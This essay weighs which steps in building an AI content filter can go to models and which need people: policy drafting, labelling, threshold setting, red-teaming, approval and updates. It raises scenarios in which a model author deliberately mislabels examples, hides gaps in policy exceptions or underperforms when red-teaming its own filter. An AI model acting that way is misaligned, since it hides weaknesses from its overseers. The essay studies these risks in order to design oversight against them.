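A model can draft a more detailed policy than most teams would, and check it for contradictions and overlooked harmless uses. But deciding which biology questions to answer means deciding whose work to obstruct, and people should make that decision because they live with the result. They should also read the exceptions closely, since a dishonest author could hide a gap there. Adding more models as reviewers won't fix a bad policy because, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out, a group of models of any size still judges the work against a specification that it didn't write and can't question.

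Writing examples suits models best, because a filter may need a million of them. People can check a random sample of the labels, which works well for ordinary mistakes. If 0.1% of 1.26 million labels are wrong, a sample of 3,000 should include about three of the wrong ones. But if an author has deliberately mislabelled only 100 examples, the same sample has about a 21% chance of including any of them. The operator could have a different model relabel the whole set and ask people to review the disagreements, though the two models may share some errors.

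Software can set the threshold once people have said how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If a text has probability *p* of being harmful, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and passing it has an expected cost of *pM*. The filter should therefore block when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. That threshold is only right if the filter's probabilities are accurate, and someone has to judge how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Leaving that judgement to the model would let it decide how much harm is acceptable.

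The AI system that wrote the filter shouldn't write the final held-out test or see it in advance. It can still help with red-teaming, because the operator can easily verify any successful attack it finds by running the attack and checking whether the forbidden text gets through. A report that no attack worked is much harder to trust, since the system may have been bad at attacking or may not have tried. The operator should therefore rely on other models and people before concluding that no weaknesses remain.

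Approval is the hardest job to hand over, because the approver has to catch whatever the earlier checks missed. A model would be quicker and might read far more of the evidence, but its approval adds little if it shares the author's blind spots or goals. Human approval has problems too, since a company's managers may want to release a product. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions, so everyone involved belongs to OpenAI. When investigating its own incidents, Anthropic brought in METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and agreed to give it transcripts and access to employees for an initial eight weeks.

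The argument for speed is strongest for revisions to an existing filter. When someone publishes a new jailbreak, a model could write a rule against it in minutes, while a full human review might take days. One compromise is to let the model tighten the filter immediately, with the new rule expiring unless people approve it. The model would need approval before loosening anything. Users would still have to put up with extra false alarms in the meantime, as programmers did after Anthropic's hurried update to Fable 5.

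Every lasting revision to the filter also needs a new test, because the earlier result applies only to the earlier version. The operator should record which model version did the checking. In Yang's study, the provider used a different version from the one requested for 50 of the 112 batches sent to one judge. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends remeasuring the overlap between models' errors after every update, since a new version of either the model that wrote the filter or the one that checks it can create a shared blind spot.
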